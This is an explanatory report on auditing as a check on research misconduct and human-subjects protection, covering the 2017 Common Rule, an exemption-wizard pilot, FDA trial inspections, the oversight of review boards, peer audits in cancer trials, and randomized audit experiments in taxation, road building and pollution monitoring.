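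The tool was a poor substitute for an audit because it doesn't stop a researcher from knowingly giving a false answer to get an exemption. It instead helps researchers who want to follow the rules but don't know them well, and penalties can't prevent their mistakes. An auditor could check the stored answers against the study's documents, and would have more to test in a list of definite answers than in a one-page summary. The agencies could have combined the tool with audits with little extra work for researchers, who would have filled in the questionnaire anyway.

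### The rule of 2017 and the years since

The final rule, *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects*, appeared in the Federal Register on 19 January 2017. The agencies again said that they wanted to protect subjects better while reducing "burden, delay, and ambiguity" for researchers. But they did not require registration or audits of exempt studies, or the use of a decision tool. The Association for Psychological Science's *Using an Automated Wizard to Process Minimal-Risk Research* says the agencies left out the tool partly because none was in wide use. Universities could still let researchers classify their own studies, but they lacked the federal safe harbour that might have persuaded cautious universities to do so.

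The rule also left boards with some of the privacy work that HHS had wanted to take away from them in 2011. People can give broad consent to future research on stored data or tissue that still carries their identifiers. Those studies are then exempt, but a board must first conduct a limited review of the consent and the privacy protections (Congressional Research Service, *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)*, 2026).

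Institutions had to comply with the rule from 21 January 2019, a year later than first planned. Under the Energy Department's version in the eCFR, studies found exempt before that date stay under the old requirements unless the institution moves them to the new ones. An auditor who suspects that a long-running study is in the wrong category therefore first has to check which requirements apply to it.

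Neither registration nor audits returned in 2025 or the first months of 2026. In April 2026 the Congressional Research Service still described the 2017 revision as the rule in force, though HHS has since listed a further revision. OHRP has moved away from the 2011 idea of covering privately funded research. In June 2025 it announced that it would remove the box on its assurance form that institutions check to volunteer to apply the Common Rule to studies without federal support. Report on Research Compliance found that OHRP had taken no further step by January 2026.

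Former federal advisers are drafting an administrative approval for such studies that would make misclassification less of an issue. One of them, Eric Mah, said on a webcast that once reviewers had judged a study to be minimal risk, they would no longer have to worry about choosing exactly the right exempt or expedited category. He called this a return to practice before a "checkbox, kind of audit culture" took hold, according to Report on Research Compliance. A reviewer would still have to judge the risk before the study began.

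The 2011 question of how to oversee research on data that cannot readily identify anyone has become more pressing. Such research falls outside the Common Rule, so a register of exempt studies would not include it. The Congressional Research Service notes that some commentators doubt whether the definition of identifiable data still protects privacy, because new technologies, including AI, make it easier to work out who the subjects are. Regulators must re-examine the definition every four years, but if a researcher re-identifies people in the meantime, the study will not be on any auditor's list.

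### How often researchers and review offices disagreed

While the agencies debated a decision tool, the Federal Demonstration Partnership, a group of ten federal agencies and 154 institutions that receive federal research money, piloted one from 2014 to 2017. The tool was an online questionnaire, or "wizard", based on OHRP's decision charts. Ten universities volunteered and supplied 542 studies, according to an Association for Psychological Science article from people who worked on the tool. Researchers took less than 15 minutes on average to complete the questionnaire. It classified each study from their answers, and the university's review office classified the same study independently.

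The tool gave a full result for only 264 of the 542 studies. It flagged roughly 30% as possibly unsuitable for automated review, such as those involving children, prisoners or an instructor's own students. It flagged another 120 because the researcher seemed to have trouble with the official definitions of "research" and "human subjects", which determine whether the rules apply at all, before any question of exemption.

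The tool and the review office agreed on 81% of the 264 studies and disagreed on about 50. The Association for Psychological Science article suggests that agreement might have been as high as 94% if the disagreements exclude at least 10 cases in which the university was stricter than federal rules required and up to 23 in which the researcher had misunderstood the exempt categories.

Setting aside the 10 cases is fair, because a researcher who follows federal rules has not misclassified a study even if the university requires more. The 23 misunderstandings should count. They may not be the software's fault, but a researcher who misreads a category will also register a study in the wrong one, and an audit is supposed to find such errors. The relevant figure for an auditor is therefore closer to 40 disagreements out of 264, or 15%.

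Researchers had probably placed fewer than 15% of the studies in this group in too light a category. The article does not separate studies that the tool wrongly exempted from those that it wrongly sent for review, and only wrongful exemptions leave subjects with less protection than the rules intend. The review offices may also have been wrong in some cases, since boards often disagree with one another. One weakness in the tool made wrongful exemptions more likely. The Association for Psychological Science reports that it did not adequately screen for sensitive information, such as drug use or crimes, when researchers also collected data that might identify people. The revised version refers such studies to the board. Under the 2011 plan, though, most of these surveys would have been excused anyway, so an error rate measured under the old categories does not apply directly to the new one.

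The pilot could also understate the problem, because it gave researchers little reason to cheat. Temple University's *IRB Wizard*, the instructions for one of the participating universities, told researchers that they would receive an "unofficial determination". They copied its reference number into their ordinary application and could not start on the tool's answer alone. If the right answers let a study begin the same day, some researchers would presumably be less careful or less honest. The 264 studies were also the easier ones, since the tool had already set aside those with obvious complications. A one-page form would not have stopped the 120 researchers who had trouble with the definitions.

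Universities that offer such tools have been cautious about relying on them. Iowa State University limits its exemption wizard to studies that have no outside funding, are run entirely by its own employees and students, and have no team member with a conflict of interest. The University of Oregon's *Exempt Self Assessment Tool Instructions* let researchers assess their own projects, but forbid them to begin until the compliance office has confirmed the exemption in writing. Oregon's tool may reduce the number of bad applications, but researchers still have to wait for the office.

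If 15% of registered studies were in too light a category, an audit of 50 would find seven or eight of them on average, provided that the auditor saw as much as the review offices did. At the 2% assumed in the earlier examples, it would find one. At the 15% rate, a university with 1,000 registered studies would have about 150 to correct, and the pilot suggests that many of them would be honest misreadings of the rules. Treating each as suspected misconduct would take a lot of work and would probably lead careful researchers to go back to asking for permission. The first few rounds of audits would be more useful for finding out which questions on the form researchers misunderstand, so that the institution can rewrite them before it starts punishing anyone.

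## Inspections and data audits of clinical trials

HHS never tried its audits of low-risk surveys, but other overseers have audited drug trials since the 1970s. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which drugs companies may sell, runs the largest American programme. FDA inspectors visit hospitals and clinics, usually after a trial has ended, and compare the results the company reported with the patients' records.

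These trials also needed prior approval from a review board. A company that wants to test a new drug in the United States must also notify the FDA, which normally has 30 days to stop the trial from starting. The inspection record therefore cannot show how many dangerous trials would start if there were no boards.

### Picking sites from a marketing application

The FDA picks most of its inspection sites from the trials in marketing applications, which companies submit with their results after they finish testing a drug. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) estimated in *Clinical Research* (2024) that 77% of inspections from fiscal 2012 to March 2023 supported the review of an application. The others were for-cause inspections and surveillance inspections, mostly of review boards.

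Deadlines explain much of this pattern. Companies pay fees towards the review of their applications, and the FDA aims to finish most reviews, including inspections, within ten months. When it is short of inspectors, it does application inspections first and postpones surveillance inspections, which officials told GAO were not time-sensitive. But surveillance inspections cover research still under way, so they could help current participants.

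One application can list hundreds of clinical investigators, generally physicians, who each run the trial at one site. A tool ranks them on 23 risk attributes, such as how many subjects they enrolled, how well the drug seemed to work at their site, how many people died or had severe reactions, and whether anyone has complained. FDA staff then usually choose three to five to inspect. If five of a trial's 100 sites had invented data and the FDA picked four sites at random, it would have about a 19% chance of picking at least one of the five. The ranking should improve those odds, unless the invented data look ordinary.

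FDA staff choose investigators to inspect from a ranking, not at random, so the results cannot show how common violations are across all trials. FDA officials said this at a workshop recorded in the Institute of Medicine's *FDA Regulatory Review* (1999). They also estimated that there were more than 30,000 investigators, of whom the agency inspected about 350 a year, or about 1%. An investigator who enrolled many patients in a trial that decided whether a drug was approved was much more likely to be inspected.

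The FDA does not require trial sites to register and keeps no full list of them. Officials told GAO that a list would be a poor use of resources, since one partial database already holds more than 350,000 investigators, many of whom take part in only one study. Without a full list, the FDA inspects few of the trials that never lead to a marketing application. If a company abandons a drug because it injured so many subjects, the FDA will not receive an application that includes the trial, though reports of the injuries may still prompt a for-cause inspection.

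The FDA receives 600 to 800 referrals a year about possible violations, and most of them are reports that review boards have to file. Replacing the boards with audits would eliminate the auditor's main source of tips.

Inspections are also concentrated in the United States. About two-thirds of the investigators in a subset of recent applications worked abroad, but most inspections of investigators took place at American sites. Officials gave GAO two reasons: American results show more about how a drug works alongside American medical care, and domestic visits take less time. Inspecting mostly American sites may miss the worst ones. According to the Institute of Medicine workshop, 17% of foreign inspections in 1997 warranted regulatory action, compared with 4% of domestic ones, though the FDA made only 36 foreign inspections that year.

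GAO found that inspections of drug research peaked in fiscal 2017 and had since fallen by nearly half. The pandemic caused much of the fall, but in fiscal 2022 the FDA still did 354 fewer inspections than in 2019. It had 102 inspectors for this work in 2023, six fewer than in 2018, and officials said they needed about 220. New recruits may need up to a year before they can do a basic inspection alone.

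Inspection numbers have since recovered. Hogan Lovells' *FDA BIMO inspection trends*, a law firm's overview, reports around 650 inspections in fiscal 2021 and over 1,000 in both fiscal 2024 and the part of fiscal 2025 it covers. These totals include inspections of animal studies and of safety reporting for drugs already on sale, which GAO left out of its count.

### Comparing the application with the records

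An inspector compares the data in the application with the original records at the site, such as hospital charts and laboratory reports. If a chart shows that a patient had a heart attack while taking the drug and the application lists none, the omission was either a mistake or deliberate. The inspector also checks whether subjects signed consent forms and met the entry criteria, and whether the site can account for its supply of the drug.

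Inconsistent details can reveal an invented record. At one site in 1997, inspectors found treatment records dated before the person who supposedly made them had started working there. According to the Institute of Medicine workshop, the investigator at another site had not told the review board or the company that subjects had died, and had enrolled a quarter of his subjects at undocumented sites.

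In the late 1990s, a domestic inspection of a clinical trial took about 70 hours, including preparation and the written report, and cost $7,350. A foreign one took 91 hours. Reviewers at headquarters also checked the paperwork for odd patterns, such as one centre whose results differed from the rest, and often spent at least half their time assessing whether the data were valid.

During the pandemic, the FDA began to examine some sites remotely by asking for documents and holding video meetings. Some of the 15 inspectors GAO interviewed said this gives a site time to edit or create records before sending them. Seven said that getting and reading the documents could take at least as long as a visit.

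### Grading the findings

The FDA gives each inspection one of three grades. "No action indicated" means the inspector found nothing significant. "Voluntary action indicated" means the inspector found violations but the agency leaves the site to correct them. "Official action indicated" means the violations are serious enough to justify a warning letter or a stronger sanction.

GAO found that 3% of inspections in fiscal 2012 to 2020 received the most serious grade. Newer figures in the FDA's *Bioresearch Monitoring (BIMO) Fiscal Year 2024 Metrics* are similar. The table shows the grades for clinical investigators alongside the 1997 results from the Institute of Medicine workshop. The 1997 row covers only domestic sites, while the later rows include foreign sites and all the products the FDA regulates.

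| Year | Inspections graded | No action | Voluntary action | Official action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 302 | 40.3% | 56.3% | 3.3% |
| 2020 | 544 | 78.9% | 20.2% | 0.9% |
| 2021 | 437 | 80.1% | 18.8% | 1.1% |
| 2022 | 504 | 81.0% | 17.3% | 1.8% |
| 2023 | 681 | 78.7% | 20.0% | 1.3% |
| 2024 | 609 | 79.5% | 18.1% | 2.5% |

The share of sites with a clean result has roughly doubled since 1997. Investigators may have become more careful, but the FDA may also have become more lenient or chosen different sites to inspect. It is impossible to tell which from the grades alone.

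Inspectors recommend a grade, and reviewers at the FDA's drug centre make the final decision. Between fiscal 2012 and 2020, the reviewers gave a milder grade in nearly 60% of the cases where an inspector had recommended the most serious one, and they very rarely gave a harsher grade than the inspector had recommended. A rough calculation from GAO's figures suggests that the most serious grade would have been about twice as common if the inspectors' recommendations had stood.

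Six of the 15 inspectors felt that some of those they inspected were not being held to account. The sample is small and inspectors tend to defend their own findings, so this does not prove that the reviewers were too lenient. Officials said that investigators sometimes produce the missing documents after the visit, which is a good reason to lower a grade. Deadlines may also discourage inspectors from recommending the most serious grade. Four inspectors said they have five days to submit a report that recommends it, but usually 30 days for any other report.

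The grade also depends on how precisely the company wrote its protocol, the plan for the trial. A site that skips a blood test on day seven has violated the protocol if it says that investigators must give the test, but not if it says that they may. FDA reviewers can still exclude data from a site that applied a vague protocol inconsistently, but they do not count the inconsistency as a violation. Any scheme that audits studies against their own registration forms would have the same weakness, because researchers could avoid violations by promising very little.

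Many studies of generic drugs test whether the body absorbs a copy of a drug in the same way as the original. These studies need a review board's approval and the subjects' consent, but FDA regulations do not specifically require researchers to follow the protocol or keep study records. An inspector who finds that a site has thrown its records away therefore usually can't cite this as a violation. By early 2024, the FDA had been planning for several years to close this gap and had postponed its draft rule five times, according to GAO.

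### What happens after a bad inspection

The trial is usually over, so the investigator cannot correct the violations, and officials told GAO that investigators often do not run another trial. The FDA's most useful response is to exclude the site's data from its decision on the drug or to ask the company for more information. In a preliminary analysis, the agency found that reviewers had recommended such steps for 21% of the brand-name applications with inspections in fiscal 2015 to 2019. Inspections therefore influence more decisions than the 3% figure suggests.

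A company chooses the sites for its trial, is supposed to monitor them, and is hurt by losing a site's data. Even so, some companies in the 1990s did not report bad investigators quickly. FDA officials told the Institute of Medicine workshop about six investigators guilty of serious misconduct, one of whom had worked on 91 applications for 47 companies. Companies had dropped these investigators' data without closing their sites. None had reported the investigators to the FDA, and the regulations did not require them to.

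The FDA can disqualify an investigator from receiving experimental drugs, but in the 1990s this took two to four years, during which the investigator could continue to run studies. The agency used milder sanctions more often, though it still uses them sparingly. Hogan Lovells counted ten warning letters from the FDA's inspection programme in 2025, all to investigators.

According to Slate (2015), the FDA inspected or obtained outside audits of 16 sites in RECORD 4, a trial of the anti-clotting drug rivaroxaban. It found falsified data at a site in Colorado, and a site in Mexico had discarded so many medical records that nobody could tell whether patients had received the drug. The FDA had to throw out the data from eight of the 16 sites and, unusually, declared the whole study unreliable. As of 2015, the published article in *The Lancet* still did not mention these findings.

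Journal articles often left out violations that the FDA had found in clinical trials. *Research Misconduct Identified by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2015), in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, covers 78 publications from trials with significant violations. Only three mentioned the violations, and no journal later published a correction or retraction that acknowledged the main problems. The inspections protected the FDA's own decisions, but doctors who relied on the journals could still be misled.

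### Who checks the review boards

If audits are meant to add to the protection that review boards provide, it matters whether anyone checks the boards. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) counts about 2,300 boards in the United States, run by about 1,800 organisations. The FDA inspected an average of 133 a year between fiscal 2010 and 2021. OHRP, the HHS office that oversees the boards, aims for three or four routine inspections a year. Over the same 12 years, it completed 29 routine inspections and 59 for cause.

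The FDA used to inspect far more review boards. It investigated 382 in fiscal 1989, according to the Pink Sheet's *FDA Conducted 316 Investigations of Clinical Researchers in 1989*, and almost 200 a year in the late 1990s. In fiscal 2024 it graded 86 inspections. The recent drop may be partly due to a 2019 change that made each inspection cover a broader range of studies.

The FDA gave its most serious grade to 4% of its board inspections, while OHRP found breaches of the rules in 52% of its routine ones. Much of the gap arises because OHRP's figure includes any breach and the FDA's includes only the most serious. OHRP also says its inspections are more thorough. Its staff sit in on a board meeting and read the files of 30 to 50 studies. But OHRP did only 29 routine inspections in 12 years, so the 52% is a very rough guide to how often other boards break the rules.

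Penalties were rare. Over the 12 years, the FDA restricted eight boards, for instance by stopping them from approving new studies, and OHRP restricted none. Two organisations closed their boards after an inspection.

Many of the violations concern paperwork. In fiscal 2023 the FDA gave written observations to 15 of the 72 boards it inspected. Some boards had not recorded votes properly or had met without a majority of their members. One had approved a study on children without establishing that the expected benefit justified the risk, which is much more likely to harm someone than a missing vote count. GAO noted that neither agency had worked out how to measure whether boards protect subjects, so an inspector can confirm that a board followed its procedures but not that its decisions were good.

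Both agencies choose which boards to inspect partly by how many studies each oversees, a number they take from the boards' own registrations. GAO found 96 organisations, with 301 boards in all, that had entered identical figures for each of their boards. One organisation had added up the studies of its eight boards and reported the combined total for each one. OHRP does not verify the numbers. In an undercover test described in 2009, GAO registered a board that did not exist.

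OHRP's investigation of the SUPPORT trial shows how slow an audit of a board's judgement can be. Between 2004 and 2009, 22 American hospitals gave premature infants either lower or higher levels of oxygen, both within professional guidelines, to see which level better prevented an eye disease that can cause blindness. More infants died in the lower-oxygen group. OHRP opened an inspection of the lead site in 2011 and concluded in 2013 that the consent forms, which the board had approved, had left out foreseeable risks, including death. It then suspended its compliance actions until it could issue guidance on what "reasonably foreseeable" meant. That guidance was still unfinished in January 2023.

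The parents had signed those forms years before OHRP objected to them. If the rule was unclear enough to need new guidance, OHRP could hardly punish the board for misreading it.

### Did audits halve serious deficiencies?

In *Much Needs to Be Done to Reduce Inappropriate Research Practices*, J. Leslie Glick, a management adviser who has argued for data audits since the 1970s, writes that serious deficiencies in clinical trials fell from 12% to 6% between 1977, when the FDA began its audits, and 1989. He names no source for the figures and treats the fall as proof that audits deter misconduct.

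The fall is probably too large to be due to chance. If each figure came from about 300 inspections, roughly the number the FDA made in 1989, 36 inspections would have found serious problems in the first year and 18 in the last. But something other than deterrence could have caused the fall, and there was no comparable group of trials without audits.

One possible cause is a change in which sites the FDA inspected. Suppose that 30% of for-cause inspections and 4% of routine ones find serious problems. If 31% of inspections are for cause, the overall rate is 12%. If the for-cause share drops to 8%, the overall rate drops to 6%, even though no investigator has changed anything. The FDA's mix of inspections may have been quite different in 1977 than in 1989.

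Audits may not be the only reason serious findings fall, because rules and grading can change too. In 1981 the FDA issued new regulations on consent and review boards, which may have improved conduct whether or not anyone feared an audit. More recently, the share of inspections given the most serious grade more than halved while the number of inspections was falling. GAO reports that the share was between 3% and 7% a year up to fiscal 2017, and only 1% or 2% in the next three years. FDA officials could give no specific reason for the drop.

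Audits probably explain some of the improvement Glick describes. Investigators who had never kept proper records would have learned what inspectors expected, and companies had a reason to watch their sites more closely once the FDA might reject the data. But the two percentages are not enough to determine how much of the fall came from audits.

The uncertainty matters for Glick's cost estimate. In 1992 he calculated that auditing all American research and development would cost $1.5 billion, or 1% of the $150 billion spent on it, and would cut the share involving questionable practices from 10–20% to 5–10%. This would save between $7.5 billion and $15 billion. The estimate assumes another halving, and also that all the money spent on questionable research is wasted. But if the second assumption holds, audits would only need to reduce questionable practices by a tenth to pay for themselves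 if the starting share was 10%, or by a twentieth if it was 20%.

Glick also provides rare data on audits of research that no regulator oversaw. In 1993 he contacted 15 biotechnology companies about such work, and nine had volunteered for data audits. Eight of the nine had found questionable practices, and two of those had also found fraud. The survey is tiny and covers the reliability of data, not injuries, so it provides little evidence about whether audits could replace review boards.

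### Peer audits in cancer trials

The National Cancer Institute (NCI) pays for networks of hospitals, called cooperative groups, to run cancer trials together. Each group audits its own members, using auditors from other hospitals in the group. They visit every institution in turn, whether or not it is under suspicion. According to the National Academies' *A Report on the Sponsors of Cancer Treatment Clinical Trials*, the trials took place within systems that provided for both protocol approval and oversight of the trial's progress.

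One network, Cancer and Leukemia Group B, visited each of its institutions three times in about nine years. Its auditors read the records of more than 2,300 patients in 459 audits and found two cases of scientific impropriety, or 0.4% of audits. Glick writes that deficiencies of all kinds fell markedly over the first seven years of audits in NCI trials. He again attributes the fall to deterrence, but audits by colleagues also taught hospitals how to keep records and what to prepare for the next audit.

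The 0.4% does not measure the rate of fraud, because the auditors examined only about five patients' records per visit. If a hospital had falsified 5% of its records, five random records would include a false one 23% of the time, and the auditors would still have to recognise it. Three rounds of visits would raise the chance of sampling a false record to 54%.

The groups could penalise hospitals that did badly in audits. ACCC, an association of cancer centres, describes the system in the Eastern Cooperative Oncology Group, which completed 447 audits between January 1989 and June 1993. A hospital that did well could expect its next audit in three years, while one that did badly might be visited sooner, suspended until it corrected major deficiencies, or expelled from the group.

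The best-known fraud in these trials was in another network, the National Surgical Adjuvant Breast and Bowel Project. Roger Poisson, a surgeon at St Luc Hospital in Montreal, began falsifying data in 1977, often to make ineligible women appear eligible. Federal investigators documented false data on 99 of the roughly 1,500 patients his hospital had enrolled. An auditor who checked the records of five of the hospital's patients at random would have had about a 29% chance of picking at least one of the 99.

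The fraud lasted 13 years. It came to light in 1990, when a member of the group's data staff noticed two versions of the same operation report with different dates. Someone at headquarters could have made this check on incoming paperwork at any time during the trial, without visiting Montreal. The public learned of the fraud only in March 1994, from a newspaper.

The Cancer Letter's *Second Irregularity In NSABP Data Found; Fisher Takes Leave As Group’s Chairman* (1994) reported on 1 April that a congressional hearing would follow on the 13th. When researchers reanalysed the group's main breast cancer trial without Poisson's patients, they still found that women who had only the tumour removed lived as long as those who lost the whole breast. The fraud had not changed the medical advice, but patients and doctors had been unable to judge that for themselves for four years.

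The same group was slow to report that some women in one of its trials of the drug tamoxifen had died of cancer of the lining of the womb, which the drug can cause. The Cancer Letter reported that the drug's manufacturer, Zeneca, asked the group about these cancers several times in 1992 and 1993 but learned of the deaths from the NCI, in December 1993. An auditor at a hospital could have confirmed that its records of the deaths were accurate, but people elsewhere who needed to know about the danger could still have been unaware of it.

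### Auditing every study

The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for American military veterans, has gone beyond sampling. In the 2010s it required compliance officers to check all consent documents every year and every study at least once every three years. A missing signature would be found within about a year, much sooner than in an FDA inspection at the end of a long trial, but a breach of the protocol could go unnoticed for up to three years.

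Checking everything ensures that no bad study is left out of the sample, but auditors may still check the wrong thing. A signed form does not prove that the subject understood it, and Klitzman and Appelbaum wanted auditors to test that understanding. The compliance officers also worked for the hospitals whose research they checked. These audits, too, were in addition to approval by a review board.

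China used the threat of inspection on a much larger scale. In July 2015 its drug regulator ordered companies with 1,622 pending applications to check their trial data and either vouch for the data or withdraw the applications. The companies had about a month to do this, and those that vouched for false data faced penalties if inspectors caught them. Companies withdrew most of the applications.

The order is evidence that a credible threat of an audit can make people act on what they already know. Companies could withdraw without penalty, but those that stayed faced a serious risk of inspection. The number of withdrawals doesn't measure fraud, because some companies probably had honest data but missing records, or decided that a minor drug was not worth checking.

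The threat also came after the trials were over. It kept doubtful drugs off the market, but the subjects had already taken them, in studies that had needed permission from the regulator and an ethics committee before they began.

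## Experiments on whether audits change behaviour

The audits of clinical trials had no comparison group, so they can't show how much an audit changes what researchers do. *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research quality* (Barnett, Zardo and Graves, 2018) addresses the question with a computer simulation. Economists have studied real audits outside research in which closer checks were assigned at random.

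### A simulation of competing laboratories

The simulation has 100 laboratories, each with a level of effort between 1 and 100. A laboratory that puts in more effort tests fewer hypotheses but produces fewer false positives, which are results that seem to confirm a false hypothesis. With effort e, a laboratory takes on a new hypothesis in each round with probability

1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(e)

and wrongly confirms a false hypothesis with probability

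0.8 / (1 + 0.2e)

Every laboratory starts with an effort of 75, which gives it a 62.5% chance of testing a new hypothesis in each round and a 5% chance of confirming any false hypothesis it tests. If it cut its effort to 1, it would test a hypothesis every round and confirm two-thirds of the false ones. Only one hypothesis in ten is true, and laboratories earn a reward for each positive result, right or wrong, so a laboratory with an effort of 1 would collect nearly nine times as many rewards as one with an effort of 75.

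After each round, the program draws ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest. It then draws ten of the survivors, and the one with the most rewards produces a "child" laboratory that inherits its effort level, occasionally with a small random change. Careless laboratories more often have the most rewards, so low effort spreads. Without audits, effort fell to the minimum in all but one of 500 runs.

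Barnett and colleagues then added audits. Every 50 rounds, auditors examine all the work of one laboratory, picked at random from those with at least 50 papers and no earlier audit. They know its exact error rate and close it if that rate is in the worst third. The audited laboratory raises its effort by five points. Its parent and children do the same, on the assumption that they keep in touch and fear being next. These audits covered 1.94% of all papers and prevented the collapse in 95% of runs.

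With an audit every 75 rounds, which covered 1.35% of papers, 71% of runs escaped. Barnett and colleagues used that version to test their assumptions one at a time.

| Change to the 1.35% version | Runs that avoided the collapse |
|---|---|
| No change | 71.4% |
| Auditors never close a laboratory | 90.0% |
| Nobody becomes more careful after an audit | 0.4% |
| Only the audited laboratory becomes more careful | 5.3% |
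| Only its parent and children become more careful | 42.6% |
| Effort rises by 1 point instead of 5 | 100.0% |
| Effort rises by 10 points instead of 5 | 9.3% |
| All laboratories start with an effort of 50 | 0.0% |

Closing bad laboratories achieves almost nothing by itself. The audits work because the program makes the audited laboratory and its relatives more careful, but it is uncertain whether real researchers would react that way. A strong reaction can also backfire, because laboratories that become much more careful publish less and lose out to careless rivals.

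In the last row, the most worrying one, the audits failed in every run. Those runs started at an effort of 50, which means a false-positive chance of about 7% instead of 5%. Barnett and colleagues concede that real laboratories may already be in such a state, in which case the world would need far more audits than they estimated.

They also say their most questionable assumption is that auditors can tell which findings are false. Random errors of up to about 20% in the auditors' counts did no damage, but such errors tend to cancel out over 50 papers, and a prejudice that all the auditors shared would not.

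In a second version, auditors look only for visible mistakes, such as a trial that reports a different outcome from the one in its protocol. A quarter of the false-positive papers contain such a mistake. Audits reduced false positives from an average of 30.2 to 12.3 per 100 papers, though individual runs varied so much that the 95% ranges with and without audits overlap widely. The paper's abstract gives this result just before the cost of auditing 1.94% of papers, but the two come from different runs. The audits for mistakes were only a quarter as frequent, and laboratories increased their effort much less in response.

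Barnett and colleagues estimate that auditing 1.94% of papers from research funded by the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, would cost $15.9 million a year. That is about $8,700 for each of 1,824 audited papers, or a month of an auditor's salary. But they also write that one auditor would handle ten papers a month, which would bring the total down to about $1.6 million. Either the stated pace or the $15.9 million total therefore seems to be off by a factor of ten. Neither total includes the cost of setting up and governing the scheme, or the time laboratories would need to answer auditors' questions.

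A proposed pilot would send auditors to five to ten laboratories, drawn at random from recent winners of public grants. *Fear of getting caught could reduce scientific misconduct* (Gibney, 2013) reports that Michael Farthing, then head of the University of Sussex, had discussed something similar at his own institution. His auditors would have checked whether raw data supported the conclusions and whether anyone had manipulated the images. He compared the effect to that of speed cameras. Both plans target unreliable results, so even a successful pilot would not show whether audits protect the people in a study.

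### Income that only the taxpayer reports

Danish tax officials and economists tested the kind of reaction that the simulation assumes. *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes their experiment on a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers. Officials thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The next year, they sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves. This design separates the effect of having been audited from the effect of expecting an audit.

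Hardly anyone evaded tax on income that an employer or a bank had already reported to the government. Evasion was substantial on income that only the taxpayer reported, such as many earnings from self-employment. Audits and threatening letters both led people to declare more of this self-reported income. They had no effect on income that others reported, where there was almost no evasion to deter.

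The threat of an audit therefore works, but an independent record can make it unnecessary. A registration notice resembles self-reported income, since the researcher writes it and nobody else confirms it. An overseer might gain more by collecting a few records from other people than by auditing more notices. For example, a hospital pharmacy's records show how much of a drug it released, and a university's accounts show how many volunteers it paid. A log that the researcher can't alter would serve the same purpose.

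Independent records help much less with surveys and interviews. If an interviewer badly upsets someone with questions about a past assault, the only record may be the interviewer's own notes. The pharmacy's figures also can't show whether the study was minimal risk in the first place, because nobody can report risk as exactly as a bank reports interest.

### Certain audits on Indonesian roads

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) could measure cheating directly, because officials who steal from a road project have less to spend on stone. The study covered 608 villages in Java that were about to surface dirt roads with sand, rock and gravel. A typical village received about $8,800 from a national programme. The government's audit agency normally checked about 4% of projects. Before construction began, Olken's team told 283 villages, in subdistricts chosen by lottery, that the agency would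 definitely audit their projects.

After the villagers finished each road, engineers dug ten holes in it to measure the materials. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken compared the resulting estimate with the cost each village had reported. He also built four short test roads to find out how much sand and gravel is lost in honest construction.

About 28% of the money for the roads was missing in villages that faced the usual odds of an audit, compared with 19% in villages that expected one. Olken estimated the reduction at about eight percentage points in most versions of his analysis, but in one it was just under five and could have been due to chance.

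The engineers measured the roads before the final round of audits, and villages that had also received an audit during construction did no better than the others. The improvement therefore seems to have come more from expecting an audit than from anything the auditors corrected.

Almost a fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was certain. The auditors found something wrong in 90% of villages, but mostly breaches of procedure. Half the villages had not kept their daily ledger properly, and 17% lacked some receipts. Such findings seldom prove theft, even if they look suspicious, and prosecutions of village officials were rare. The main penalty was embarrassment, because the auditors read their results aloud at a public meeting. Village heads who faced re-election within two years had more to lose, and Olken estimates that audits brought missing money down to about 6% in their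 villages. The experiment raised one term of the deterrence formula, the chance of an audit, to 100%, but the chance of proving a violation and the size of the penalty remained low for most officials.

Some officials may have switched to a form of favouritism that the auditors did not examine. Relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road in audited villages than in other villages, and relatives of village officials were eight points more likely. These effects are large, since only about 30% of households had any paid work on the project. Olken considers corruption a plausible explanation but not a proven one, since an official anxious to build a good road might also hire people he trusted.

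Researchers could shift their efforts in the same way. If auditors count signed consent forms, a researcher can collect every signature and still hurry through the explanation. Klitzman and Appelbaum proposed that auditors test what subjects understood, but researchers might coach subjects for the test.

A research overseer is also unlikely to audit everything. Olken compared a 4% chance of an audit with a 100% chance and tested nothing in between. If the effect grew in proportion to the audit rate, an increase from 4% to 20% would reduce missing money by little more than one percentage point. But the effect may not be proportional, because people who hear that audits have become five times as common might overreact or barely respond.

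Olken also invited hundreds of villagers to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. On average, this made little difference to the total missing. *Monitoring Corruption*, a manuscript by Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), builds on his experiment. They report that the villagers' involvement substantially reduced missing money where no audit was coming, but that the effect disappeared where one was. They argue that people put less work into watching officials when they expect a competent auditor to do it.

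The finding needs confirmation, but it matters for how an audit office should treat complaints. Nurses, students and data clerks see far more of a study than an auditor who visits one study in twenty. If they stopped speaking up because they assumed the audit office was already dealing with the problem, the office could know less than before.

### Who pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that are likely to pollute heavily must choose and pay an auditor to check their emissions every year. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the usual price of an audit, about 24,000 rupees or $500, was often too low to cover the measurements, and that some auditors had apparently not taken them.

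The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator, which, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, approved the changes and took part in the study team. Their sample was 473 factories. Roughly half continued as before, and the rest, chosen at random, came under new arrangements for two years:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
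- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned more than those whose readings were furthest off.

Under the old arrangements, 29% of readings falsely showed a factory within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would presumably attract less attention than very low ones. Duflo and colleagues write in a summary of the experiment that auditors reported 7% of factories over the limit for particulates, a harmful form of air pollution, when the true figure was 59%.

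The new arrangements cut false reports of compliance by 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly where the factory wasn't paying them, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. Dishonest auditors could already lose their licences under the old rules, but that threat had evidently not been enough.

The audits reduced the factories' pollution as well as the errors in the paperwork. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount relative to the differences between factories. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from accurate figures because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

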